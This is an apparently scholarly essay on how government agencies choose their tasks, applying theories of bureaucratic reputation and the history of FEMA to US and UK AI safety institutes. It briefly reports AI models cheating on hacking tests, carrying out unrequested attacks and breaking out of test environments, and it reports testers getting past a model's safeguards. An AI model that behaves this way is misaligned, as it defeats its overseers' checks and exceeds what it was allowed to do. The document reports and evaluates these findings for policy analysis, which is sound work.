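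The institute survived a change of president, and its supporters may have helped. But the new administration also had its own reasons to keep the institute, because it wanted tests for cyber-attacks and weapons and the institute could run them. Some people told ABC News that closeness to the White House might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Wilson's agency heads would think those gains were not worth the closeness, though the institute may not have had much choice.

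The protection is probably weak partly because few of these supporters would lose much if the institute closed. Wilson argued in 1975 that a programme becomes very hard to change once it gives particular benefits to a particular group, as the University of Vermont's *James Q. Wilson’s “The Rise of the Bureaucratic State”* recounts. Ellison gives the example of farmers, who support the Department of Agriculture because of its subsidies and trade policies. An AI institute has no subsidies to hand out, so a university in the consortium might regret losing the meetings but would hardly fight for them as farmers fight for subsidies.

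Supporters of testing may also decide that it does not require a government institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors to run the tests, assign them to companies, and collect fees from the companies that opt in. Congress could adopt this plan without adding researchers to the US institute.

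### Depending on companies for access

The companies whose models an AI institute tests may have the most to gain from it. That raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Agency Clientele Relationships* summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's explanation. Producers are fewer than consumers, so they can organise more easily, and each has more at stake. They therefore give a regulator more political support and tend to get policies they like.

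An industry can capture an agency more easily when the agency depends on it for information. The US Grazing Service, later part of the Bureau of Land Management, was supposed to control how many animals grazed on public land. Ellison attributes its failure to local economic interests, members of Congress who sided with ranchers, and its reliance on ranchers for information. An AI institute similarly depends on companies, because it can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, but they did so voluntarily.

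An AI institute has no licences to grant or prices to set, so a company would want subtler favours. It might hope for milder wording in a report or official approval to mention to customers, or try to influence which subjects the institute chooses. A company has much to gain from government tests on nerve agents or pathogens, since officials may have classified knowledge that its own staff lack. It has less to gain from a test for discrimination, because an unfavourable result could help somebody sue. Capture theory therefore predicts a drift towards security work. But a staff of AI researchers or a minister worried about defence would produce much the same drift, so it is hard to tell from the drift which theory is right.

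Wilson himself gave the best reply to the capture argument. He and his former students studied nine regulatory agencies for *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), and he took the results as evidence that capture was not inevitable. John DiIulio, who later worked with him, explains why in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*. Courts had made it easier for all kinds of people to challenge an agency, and a typical agency now faced a "fiercely competitive collection of critics" instead of one loyal industry. Officials also cared about their own convictions and their professional colleagues' opinions. Cuéllar's *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking* adds that agencies can gain some independence by building coalitions of supporters inside and outside government.

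The part about courts doesn't help an AI institute much, because a body that makes no binding decisions gives people little to challenge in court. The rest of the reply applies. Researchers who hope to work in the field for decades have reputations to protect, and a company that refused access after a critical report would look bad if its competitors kept cooperating.

The institutes have published findings that must have been unwelcome to companies. In November 2024, three months after its agreement with Anthropic, the US institute reported on an upgraded version of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brookings recounts that the institute's researchers used publicly known methods to get past the model's safeguards, and the model then gave answers it should have refused. In July 2026, the UK institute reported that all five models it tested had cheated on hacking tasks. The US report doesn't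 seem to have deterred companies from cooperating, since in May 2026 they were still giving the US institute versions of their models with weakened safeguards.

This is good evidence against complete capture, but it doesn't rule out partial capture. Other companies' models had weak safeguards too, so the finding about Claude probably drove few customers away from Anthropic. Publishing a result that might force a company to cancel a launch would take more independence.

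It is harder to tell why the American institute later stopped publishing reports. Some critics told ABC News that its findings might be altered or muted out of deference to the technology industry. But OpenAI was asking for a stronger institute at about the time Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. That doesn't rule out industry pressure, since a company could want a well-funded tester that keeps its results private, but the White House had at least as much opportunity to discourage publication.

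Models that anyone can download can be used to test for the milder kind of capture, because an institute needs no company's permission to study them. If fear of losing access affects what an institute publishes, it should criticize these models more harshly than equally flawed ones from companies it depends on. The comparison would have to exclude Chinese models or treat them separately, because an American or British government may have other reasons to want their flaws publicized.

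## When a good reputation lets an agency keep its own mission: the FEMA case

Outside supporters protect an agency better if they believe that nobody else could do its work. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) built a theory of agency power on this idea. He asked why, in the early twentieth century, officials at the US Department of Agriculture and the Post Office could push through policies that powerful politicians opposed, while officials at the Interior Department could not.

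He defines officials as autonomous when they act as they wish and politicians and organised interests defer to them despite preferring something else. An agency is not autonomous in this sense if it does what it wants because its minister wants the same thing.

Carpenter thinks politicians defer to an agency under two conditions. The agency needs a reputation for providing something that nobody else can, because politicians who can get the same service elsewhere don't have to put up with its views. Its supporters also have to come from different parties, classes and industries. He adds that these reputations rested on real ability, since the autonomous agencies had more talented and efficient staff than other agencies.

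One of his cases is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture, who wanted control of the national forest reserves, then held by the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, soon to be one of the most powerful Speakers of the House, denounced the transfer in 1903 and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised the bureau's expertise and won over women's clubs, the Sierra Club, the National Board of Trade and associations of western ranchers, which had little else in common. Congress gave him the forests in 1905. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law had never mentioned, and Congress did little about it.

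Giving people money was evidently not enough to make an agency powerful. The Interior Department managed vast public lands and paid pensions to Civil War veterans, so it had beneficiaries in every state. Yet it was among the weakest departments in Washington, and Congress ignored its proposals for reforming the pension system.

### Floods or bombs, 1948 to 1979

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the American government's response to disasters. It and its predecessors had to divide their effort between natural disasters, which happen every year, and nuclear or terrorist attacks, which are rare and could be far worse. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) used Carpenter's theory to explain how they chose.

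The first civil defence plans covered both war and natural disasters. In 1948 Russell Hopley, who directed the planning, proposed an organisation that would help in natural disasters "even though it may never have to be used for war". Supporters of civil defence liked this arrangement because they expected towns to prepare more willingly for a nuclear attack if the same equipment was also useful in a flood.

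The balance didn't last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Korean War began the next year, and Congress created a Federal Civil Defense Administration that worked mostly on surviving a nuclear attack. The government still helped after 180 natural disasters between January 1953 and June 1964, but it put far more resources into preparing for war.

Civil defence spending rose and fell with politicians' interest in it. In 1977 dollars, it was between $100 million and $300 million in most years from 1951 to 1973. It reached nearly $600 million in 1961, during the Berlin crisis with the Soviet Union, when President Kennedy called for a comprehensive programme. By the 1970s it was down to about $100 million a year. Soviet missiles could by then arrive within minutes, and presidents preferred to spend money on weapons.

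Civil defence officials could not rely on a large following to prevent this decline. Roberts wrote in 2004 that Americans had joined civil defence programmes "in droves", but a later chapter by Roberts, *Private Choices, Public Harms*, cited studies from the period that put participation at only 4.5%. The lower figure fits Carpenter's theory better, because under that theory a large and varied membership should have made the agency harder to cut.

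State governments had grown tired of dealing with so many federal disaster offices, and in 1979 President Carter merged more than 100 programmes into FEMA. The programmes had reported to 20 congressional committees, and to avoid a fight with them, Carter moved each programme's political appointees into the new agency along with its staff. One participant compared the result to making a cake with the eggs still in their carton. FEMA now had civil defence staff from the Pentagon, disaster relief staff who were used to working closely with the White House, and fire specialists, and each group had its own idea of the agency's job.

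### The security turn and its failure

FEMA's first director tried to stress what floods and wars had in common. President Ronald Reagan had a strong interest in the Soviet threat, and in 1981 he gave the job to Louis Giuffrida, who had run a counterterrorism training centre for him in California. Giuffrida wanted FEMA to lead the government's response to terrorism. He asked the agency's lawyer whether he could rename FEMA the "Office of Civil Defense", but he couldn't, because its name was in a statute.

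Giuffrida overreached in other ways too. His staff helped draft a secret plan for a national crisis that would have suspended the Constitution and put FEMA in control of the country. Reagan never acted on it. In August 1984 the attorney general objected that a draft order gave FEMA powers beyond its proper role as a coordinator. Other officials resented FEMA's attempt to take part in security for that year's Los Angeles Olympics. Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement.

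Because FEMA had a weak reputation, it couldn't resist a president and director who wanted it to work on security, and it couldn't get the Justice Department and the FBI to make room for it when it tried to do so.

FEMA was also doing its ordinary work badly. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, FEMA kept asking local officials what they needed, but they were too overwhelmed to say. President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put his transportation secretary in charge. According to a Hoover Institution article, FEMA's hurricane team had to buy walkie-talkies from a consumer electronics chain, while its national security division had satellite phones.

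The National Academy of Public Administration, which investigated for Congress, found that about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget, not counting the disaster relief fund, were for national security emergencies. It recommended moving resources to natural disasters. William Cumming, who had worked in FEMA's legal office since the agency began, thought the security division was a scapegoat. He told Roberts that the division had shared its equipment since 1984, and that FEMA had too few people and too little money to do both jobs.

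### Witt and "all hazards"

James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, became FEMA's director in 1993. One congressman had introduced a bill to abolish FEMA, and Witt asked him for a year to fix the agency. Witt also spoke to the chairs of all 20 committees with a stake in it. During that summer's floods in the Midwest, he spent two days calling every member of Congress from the nine affected states.

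Witt reorganised FEMA around a principle called "all hazards", which emergency managers in states and cities had come to favour. It gave priority to plans and equipment useful in any disaster over those designed for one kind. In practice, this seemingly neutral principle favoured natural disasters, because a flood and a hurricane have more in common with each other than either has with a nuclear attack. One longtime employee told Roberts that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others".

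Staff and money moved as well. Witt replaced the security division with a small office, reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff, and revoked the security clearances of nearly 40% of those who had them. In 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act, and FEMA moved $146 million that the act had authorised, plus $50 million in other defence-related money, to natural disasters and all-hazards work. Witt also cut ten posts for political appointees and began a mitigation programme to reduce damage in advance, for example by moving buildings out of floodplains.

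FEMA's reputation recovered quickly. Roberts found that nearly all newspaper editorials about the agency were negative before the reorganisation, and that all were positive or neutral from 1995 to 2002.

### Refusing counterterrorism

After terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, White House officials began to ask FEMA to do more about terrorism. The agency could have trained firefighters and police for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but it declined, and the Defense and Justice Departments ran the training instead. A former civil defence official said he had asked Witt twice and Witt had refused. Witt said he had asked the attorney general to move the Justice Department's programme to FEMA and she had said no. Roberts couldn't settle which account was right, but natural disasters were plainly Witt's priority. Witt liked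 to point out that only two of the more than 500 emergencies and major disasters FEMA dealt with in the 1990s had involved terrorism.

FEMA faced a harder test under George W. Bush, whose first director of the agency, Joe Allbaugh, wanted it to do more work on terrorism and less on mitigation. In 2001 Allbaugh ended Project Impact, which paid for towns to prepare for disasters. An earthquake then struck Seattle, one of the programme's model cities, and the mayor said on national television that Project Impact was why there was so little damage. FEMA staff and local officials protested, and Congress restored the money. Roberts notes that Seattle was also lucky, since an earthquake closer to the city could have been devastating.

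After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security, whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism. The department's leaders told a team to write an entirely new national plan for responding to disasters. The first draft, in May 2003, was 53 pages long and listed natural disasters as one of five kinds of emergency. State and local officials disliked its new vocabulary and had already spent a lot on plans that used the old one. The team then wrote 11 pages that added terrorism to the existing all-hazards procedures. Roberts concluded that FEMA's reputation for handling natural disasters had let it keep its mission.

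### How good the evidence is

Roberts combined archival research with interviews and the count of editorials. The paper refers to interviews with 23 current or former senior FEMA employees or emergency managers, all but one of whom brought up "all hazards" unprompted when discussing the agency's mission. An appendix lists 29 interviews, only three of them with FEMA's national security staff. People who had made their careers in emergency management were likely to admire the reorganisation, so the interviews are better evidence that the staff shared a mission than that the mission made FEMA powerful.

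The editorials are a more independent but rough measure. Roberts classified them himself, the *Washington Post* supplied more than any other paper, and there were never more than 14 of one kind in a year. They also measure how FEMA looked to editors. Roberts acknowledges that the agency was giving out more money and that Witt was lucky not to face a catastrophic disaster.

A bigger problem for the theory is that FEMA turned towards natural disasters in 1993, when its reputation was about as bad as it had ever been. Reputation therefore can't explain why FEMA chose that mission, only why it could keep it later. An agency with no reputation might have made the same choice, because the Cold War had ended, the armed services committees had lost interest in civil defence, and both President Clinton and Congress wanted faster disaster relief.

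Most of the earlier history has the same weakness, because the agency and its superiors usually wanted similar things.

| Period | Reputation | What its superiors wanted most | What the agency emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Little of its own | Nuclear defence | Nuclear defence |
| 1981–1985 | Weak | Civil defence and other security work | Security, with little success |
| 1993–1995 | Poor, then improving | Better disaster relief | Natural disasters |
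| 1996–2000 | Strong | Disaster relief, though some officials wanted counterterrorism | Natural disasters |
| 2001–2003 | Strong | Counterterrorism | Natural disasters |

Only the period in the last row clearly meets Carpenter's definition, because it is the only one in which the agency's political superiors wanted something else and gave way. Even then, the objections to the new plan came largely from states and cities, which had their own reasons to dislike it.

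The history suggests that a strong reputation can help an agency keep its own mission. Politicians who feared a rare attack could direct agencies with weak reputations to prepare for one, although the 1948 plan had covered both attacks and more frequent disasters. When FEMA had a strong reputation, it kept working on frequent disasters for a while despite pressure to change.

Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, starts from the less flattering premise that organisations are tools, which their masters need not use for official purposes. On this view, FEMA was no more independent under Witt than under Giuffrida; its masters under Witt simply gained from disaster relief. Some evidence supports this. According to the Heritage Foundation's *FEMA and Federalism*, FEMA dealt with an average of 88 disaster declarations a year from 1993 to 2000, almost triple the average of the previous 12 years.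 Roberts cites the economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel, who found that from 1991 to 1999 presidents declared disasters more often in states that mattered to them politically, and that spending was higher in states represented on the congressional committees that oversaw FEMA.

But money doesn't seem to have been enough to give FEMA a good reputation. Its reputation collapsed during the first six years of George W. Bush's presidency, even though the Heritage Foundation counts more than 126 declarations a year in that period.

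### Hurricane Katrina

Roberts presented his paper in September 2004. Less than a year later, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees protecting New Orleans and flooded about 80% of the city. Around 1,100 people died in Louisiana, and FEMA's slow response made the agency a national symbol of incompetence again.

Roberts gave some warning of this in 2004, when he wrote that FEMA had lost its direct access to the president and that it would take years to see whether its mission survived. Witt told Roberts that he had "literally" had to introduce the new director, Michael Brown, to members of Congress. One committee chairman had turned to Witt for help with wildfire relief because nobody at Homeland Security returned his calls.

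A later study, *The Political Economy of FEMA*, fits this account. After the merger, states that were politically important to the president still got more disaster declarations, but states with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer got more money. Congress may therefore have had less reason to protect the agency.

FEMA had also lost people. By 2005 it had about 2,500 permanent staff, down from about 3,000 in the early 1990s, and 15% to 20% of its posts were vacant. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina, describes a "brain drain" of experienced emergency managers. The number of political appointees rose from 22 after Witt's reorganisation to 38 by 2002. FEMA asked for $100 million for catastrophe planning in fiscal year 2004, and the department refused.

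Accounts differ on how much money FEMA lost. Brown testified that the Department of Homeland Security had taken $77.9 million from it between fiscal years 2003 and 2005, and said FEMA's discretionary budget had fallen by 14.8%. The department's finance chief admitted that it had taken $25 million. Its deputy secretary said that these charges paid for shared services, such as copier maintenance, at a lower price.

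The best evidence that counterterrorism displaced other work comes from the grants that helped states and cities prepare for emergencies. In January 2004 the homeland security secretary moved many of these programmes from FEMA to another office. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the House committee on Katrina, found that most such grants had to have a terrorism purpose. The head of homeland security in New Orleans asked for some cheap aluminium boats so that firefighters and police could rescue people from floods, but the department turned him down.

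The same report contains evidence on the other side. Congress's auditors concluded in July 2005 that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities in the department's planning for emergency workers would apply to any kind of disaster. Grants had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment with more than one use, mostly radios and other communications gear. According to the Hoover Institution article, grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005, and confusion about how terrorism fitted into existing plans was more to blame than a lack of money. The Heritage Foundation argues that FEMA had never had the resources for a disaster as large as Katrina.

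FEMA was clearly weaker in 2005 than in 2000. It is much less clear that Witt's FEMA would have coped with Katrina, because it never faced anything comparable, and state and local officials also made serious mistakes. The main question for the theory of reputation, though, is whether FEMA kept its mission, and it did so mostly on paper. Its leaders and the national plan still used the phrase "all hazards", but Homeland Security could undermine FEMA's preparation for hurricanes without ordering it to stop, by moving the grants elsewhere and refusing requests for money.

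Roberts's conclusion therefore holds for about two years after the attacks, but not much longer. In *Private Choices, Public Harms*, Roberts calls FEMA's success in the 1990s "the exception, not the rule". A reputation seems to fade unless the agency keeps the people and political connections that produced it. It can also disappear within days if the agency fails publicly.

Congress later gave FEMA some legal protection. A 2006 law requires Homeland Security to keep FEMA as a distinct body and forbids the department's secretary to reduce its functions substantially without an act of Congress. But the department still used some of FEMA's resources for other purposes. *Managing an Administrative Emergency* (Knapp, 2020) cites a report that the Trump administration diverted $10 million from FEMA to immigration detention.

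### What this predicts for AI institutes

Carpenter's theory predicts that an AI institute will follow its political superiors, because it probably does not yet meet either of his conditions. Its staff may have unusual skills and early access to models, but AI companies, private auditors and intelligence agencies can also test them. Its supporters are mostly people who already work on AI. Pinchot could call on ranchers and women's clubs for support, but few people in such groups today would know what an AI institute does.

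FEMA had several advantages that AI institutes lack.

| | FEMA in the late 1990s | AI institutes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives something from it | Disaster victims and local governments in every state | Ministers, officials and AI companies |
| How often the public sees its work | More than 500 emergencies and disasters in a decade | A small number of reports, with some findings secret |
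| The profession behind it | Emergency managers in every state, with their own associations | Model evaluators, a young and small profession |
| Time to earn a good reputation | About 15 years | About three years so far |

The first difference is probably the most important. A flooded town knows its help came from FEMA, and its member of Congress can take some of the credit, which matters because voters reward direct relief payments. An AI institute has no such recipients. Grateful recipients aren't enough to give an agency autonomy, as the Interior Department shows, but an agency without them has to win support in some other way. The UK institute, for example, has so far relied on its standing with companies and other parts of government.

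FEMA's superiors pushed it towards rare risks because they were afraid of the Soviet Union and later of terrorists, so its history doesn't show that weak agencies always drift that way. A weak AI institute whose minister worried mainly about fraud should move towards fraud just as readily. We also can't tell from FEMA's history whether it focused on nuclear war and terrorism because they were rare or because they were matters of national security, since they were both and floods were neither.

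A strong AI institute also wouldn't necessarily prefer to work on frequent harms. FEMA gained from working on hurricanes because it could visibly help the victims, whereas an AI institute can't refund someone who has lost money to a cloned voice. Its best chance of a wide reputation may be to warn accurately of dangers that others missed. That would favour work on hacking over work on biological weapons, because hacking attacks happen often enough to show whether the institute was right, while a biological attack may never happen.

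Security work may also make autonomy harder to gain. Carpenter left military and diplomatic agencies out of his study, partly because the Constitution gives presidents more authority over foreign policy. An American institute that works mainly on national security is closer to those agencies than to the Forest Service. It may also have to keep its best results secret, which would prevent it from using them to build a public reputation.

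The prediction would be wrong if a minister or president tried to end an institute's programme and had to back down because outsiders defended it. FEMA's superiors had to back down in this way over Project Impact in 2001, but British campaigners did not force a similar reversal over bias testing in 2025.

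## The UK institute before and after its 2025 change of name

In February 2025 the British government gave its AI institute a new name and a narrower mandate. Because the change has an exact date and the institute published work before and after it, the case offers a test of how far a mandate determines an agency's tasks. If the mandate mattered, the institute should afterwards have done less work on the subjects that ministers excluded and more on those they added.

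### The first remit and the first projects

The institute began with a wide remit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of people losing control of AI completely. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gives an even looser mission, which could justify almost any research project: to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances.

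Ministers already cared more about some risks than others, though. They launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* says the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. The government accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate jobs on a large scale, but thought existing bodies were better placed to deal with these problems.

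The AI Safety Institute still took social questions seriously in its early hiring. In a progress report from early 2024, it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as research director to lead its work on societal impacts. By then it had hired 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before their release.

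The institute published its first technical results in May 2024. They covered hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its blog posts. In August it announced a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It chose loss of control as the programme's focus. As part of its work on society that year, it studied whether people want AI to be more human-like and offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects across society. At the end of the year, it and the US institute jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

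### What the minister changed

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his own department was dealing with those through its work on the safe adoption of AI and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing bias.

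Kyle had also launched the institute's criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, "open or closed". The institute later measured how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and it worked with its American counterpart to assess one downloadable model, Kimi K3. It might well have done this without Kyle's instruction, because downloadable models were improving quickly.

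Official accounts differ on whether the institute's focus changed with its name. In a written statement on the day of Kyle's letter, the UK government said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Kyle promised in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that the focus had been on security from the start. Critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact thought the country was losing something. In December, the institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025).

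The institute's mandate changed, because it included bias in 2023 and excluded it in 2025. Whether the institute's tasks also changed depends on how much work on bias it had been doing.

### A count of the publications

The table sorts the 97 blog posts that the institute listed between February 2024 and October 2026. Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and one-line summary. The last row includes posts about methods, tools or partnerships, and posts about several risks at once. Some posts have no date, but the list runs from newest to oldest, so the dates around them show which period they belong to.

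| Main subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and misbehaviour by models | 1 | 18 |
| Hacking | 1 | 9 |
| People and society | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 6 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and mixed subjects | 20 | 26 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

None of the 25 earlier posts is mainly about bias or freedom of speech. Some of the broader posts may have touched on these subjects, but the institute had published very little on them when the minister excluded them. On this evidence, the government's claim of continuity is more accurate about the institute's tasks, but the critics were right that its mandate changed. The critics could fairly reply that the institute might have started work on bias later if the subject had stayed in its remit.

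Crime went from no posts to three, so Kyle's new team did add something. But three out of 72 is not much for a subject that made up half of the minister's examples. This fits the prediction that if staff choose tasks that suit their skills, fraud will get less work than its place in official speeches suggests. Beaumont's review of 2025 lists ten achievements, and none of its headings is about crime or society.

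Work on loss of control increased the most. Kyle's letter had mentioned this risk only near the end, as a concern for the future. Five of the 18 posts on loss of control could also be classed as hacking, because they describe models that misbehaved during hacking tests, carried out attacks nobody had asked for, or could break out of a closed test environment. Hacking would then lead by 14 posts to 13. Either way, the two subjects account for well over half of the later posts that have a single subject.

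The count certainly understates the work on weapons. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists "dual-use science" among the institute's main subjects but deliberately gives no details of it. Posts also differ greatly in size, since one may announce a partnership and another may report a year-long study. Because the earlier period has only five single-subject posts, the table is better evidence of what the institute added than of how the proportions changed.

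### How the institute tests for crime

According to the research agenda, in the criminal misuse team's first months the institute worked with other parts of government to write a set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. It reworded these requests to make a much larger set and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one.

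This is the same kind of test the institute's evaluators already ran for weapons and hacking, applied to crime. It produces a score for every model, and developers can use the results to train models to refuse more often. It doesn't measure how many people lose money or whether a criminal would have found the same advice online. The agenda acknowledges that the tests used only text and single requests, and measured only whether the model complied. They didn't cover voice cloning, which matters a great deal for fraud, although the institute planned to add audio and video.

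Work on child sexual abuse images also took time. The February 2025 press release listed it as a focus of the new team. In May the agenda still listed it as an area the institute was "exploring", and a post on its approach followed in December. A minister can create a team quickly, but the team then needs time to find people and methods.

### Persuasion, companionship and other social questions

The institute's work on society grew after the change of name. Two of the six risk areas in the 2025 agenda are social. Human influence covers manipulation, persuasion and emotional bonds with chatbots. Societal resilience, which the agenda describes as new for 2025, covers what happens when people and businesses come to depend on AI.

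The human influence team mostly runs experiments on people. In one, a "detective" chats with a "target", who has instructions either to be honest or to lie, and tries to work out the target's gender. A chatbot can play either part, so researchers can compare its skill at deception with a person's. The agenda justifies the experiment partly by calling deception a critical link in the chain that leads to loss of control. It also suggests that the team's expertise could help researchers study cyber-attacks that rely on tricking people. Researchers in a security institute evidently have good reason to describe social research as security research, so it is hard to tell from official descriptions whether the mandate changed the work or only the reasons staff gave for it.

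Other projects have much less to do with security. The persuasion study in *Science* had more than 76,000 participants. The institute has also studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. In February 2026 it published a pilot study of how much AI raises people's productivity at common work tasks.

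The new societal resilience team chose four priorities, which the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, for example in energy grids
- emotional dependence on chatbots
- fraud and crime
- instability in financial markets

Only the third is clearly a matter of security or crime in the sense Kyle used. The team said it chose by looking for serious harms from current or near-term models that it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". This is unusually direct evidence that measurability affects an institute's choice of tasks, because the team itself named it as a criterion.

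Emotional dependence on AI could become a common problem. In December 2025, The Guardian reported that a survey by the institute had found that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. The figure measures use rather than dependence, and many of those people may have benefited. But the survey shows that, ten months after its change of name, a "security" institute was still asking the public about an everyday experience with no obvious connection to weapons or crime.

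### Money and people up to late 2026

The new mandate brought no lasting increase in funding. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9% cut followed by a flat budget that inflation would reduce further in real terms. DSIT no longer exists, so its successors may revise these plans.

The budget isn't divided by subject, but grants give a rough idea of priorities. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, through which the institute funds outside research, had £27 million, including contributions from partners. The institute had also made 20 grants for systemic safety, worth £4 million at most if none exceeded the advertised maximum of £200,000. Some of that gap reflects the partners' preferences, but they were contributing to a programme the institute had designed.

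The technical staff grew from about two dozen in early 2024 to over a hundred. The leadership changed more than once. Beaumont was still interim director in mid-2026, but by November de Zoete and Burnikell were the directors. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024 and also the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both full-time jobs in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

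Summerfield stayed on after the change of mandate. The AI Security Institute still named him as research director in mid-2026, two years after hiring him to lead the work on society. In October it was advertising for an engineering lead on human influence, alongside jobs in biology, alignment and cyber. Units outside an agency's mission usually struggle to get senior people, so this is a sign that human influence is more central to the institute than its name suggests.

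By late 2026 the institute's most prominent message was about loss of control. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he quoted the letter before a parliamentary committee the next day. Though they "remain highly uncertain", they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Burnham then called on governments to agree that humans must always retain control over AI.

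The institute had been working on loss of control since 2024, under two earlier prime ministers, so the letter and the speech are not good evidence that the prime minister set its agenda. The staff could easily have influenced the minister, though both were also reacting to recent events, including an AI-assisted attack on the pensions ministry the week before.

### What ministers can do without a law

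No statute established the institute, so none of these changes needed a vote in Parliament. Kyle renamed the institute in a speech. FEMA's first director could not have renamed that agency this way. Kyle also narrowed the institute's remit, gave it a team and told it which models to test, all within a fortnight.

Burnham went further in July 2026, when he broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office would drive the government's overall AI strategy. The same reorganisation moved online safety and disinformation to the culture department, a fraud authority to the pensions ministry, and the government's equality office out of the Cabinet Office. If the institute would rather not work on those subjects, it can now more easily say that they belong to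 another part of government. The AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), suggested a similar division. Narayan gave the institute a significant role in technical standards, but spoke of tackling new social harms with the culture secretary.

The reorganisation also weakened Kyle's reason for excluding bias. He had assured Onwurah in a letter that his own department was dealing with it, but this gave her very little to enforce, and 17 months later the government abolished the department. The July announcement mentions neither of the two pieces of work he had cited. In August, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026), Onwurah complained that media reports of where DSIT's teams were going remained "unconfirmed" by ministers.

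Ministers have much less power over the companies, which share their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the institute's early access to models has been under threat. A minister could order the institute to test every new model before release, but it couldn't do so if companies refused access. Companies' willingness to share their models therefore limits the institute's tasks too.

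### Which explanations fit

The British case separates some of the explanations better than others.

| Observation | Fits | Harder to explain by |
|---|---|---|
| Very little published on bias before 2025 | Culture, fear of hostile constituencies | The 2023 mandate, measurability |
| A criminal misuse team in 2025 | Ministers' control | Culture |
| Few posts on crime since then | Culture | Close control by ministers |
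| More work on persuasion and emotional dependence | Culture, measurability, fear of hostile constituencies | A strict security mandate |
| Many hacking tests | All of these | None of these |

The most informative comparison is between bias and emotional dependence. Both are everyday problems, neither is a matter of national security, and researchers can study both with fairly cheap tests or surveys. Yet ministers excluded bias, and a few months later the institute made emotional dependence a priority. The obvious difference is political. People argue bitterly over what counts as bias, and the written statement listed "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" as something the institute doesn't centre on. Hardly anybody argues that teenagers should become dependent on chatbots. This comparison supports Wilson's rule about avoiding hostile constituencies better than the one between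 bias and fraud, because fraud also differs from bias in being a crime.

The persuasion and voting studies fit the same rule less well, since elections are very contentious. However, a researcher can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions without deciding which opinions are right. The institute seems willing to study politics when it doesn't have to take sides.

Staff culture also explains a good deal, but partly because the theory can fit many outcomes. It could predict work on loss of control, hacking or persuasion at an institute with alignment researchers, security experts and a cognitive scientist in senior posts. Its prediction about crime was riskier, and the small number of posts supports it. A change of research director would be the best future test. If the human influence team shrank after Summerfield left, while ministers' wishes stayed the same, its work probably depended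 on him.

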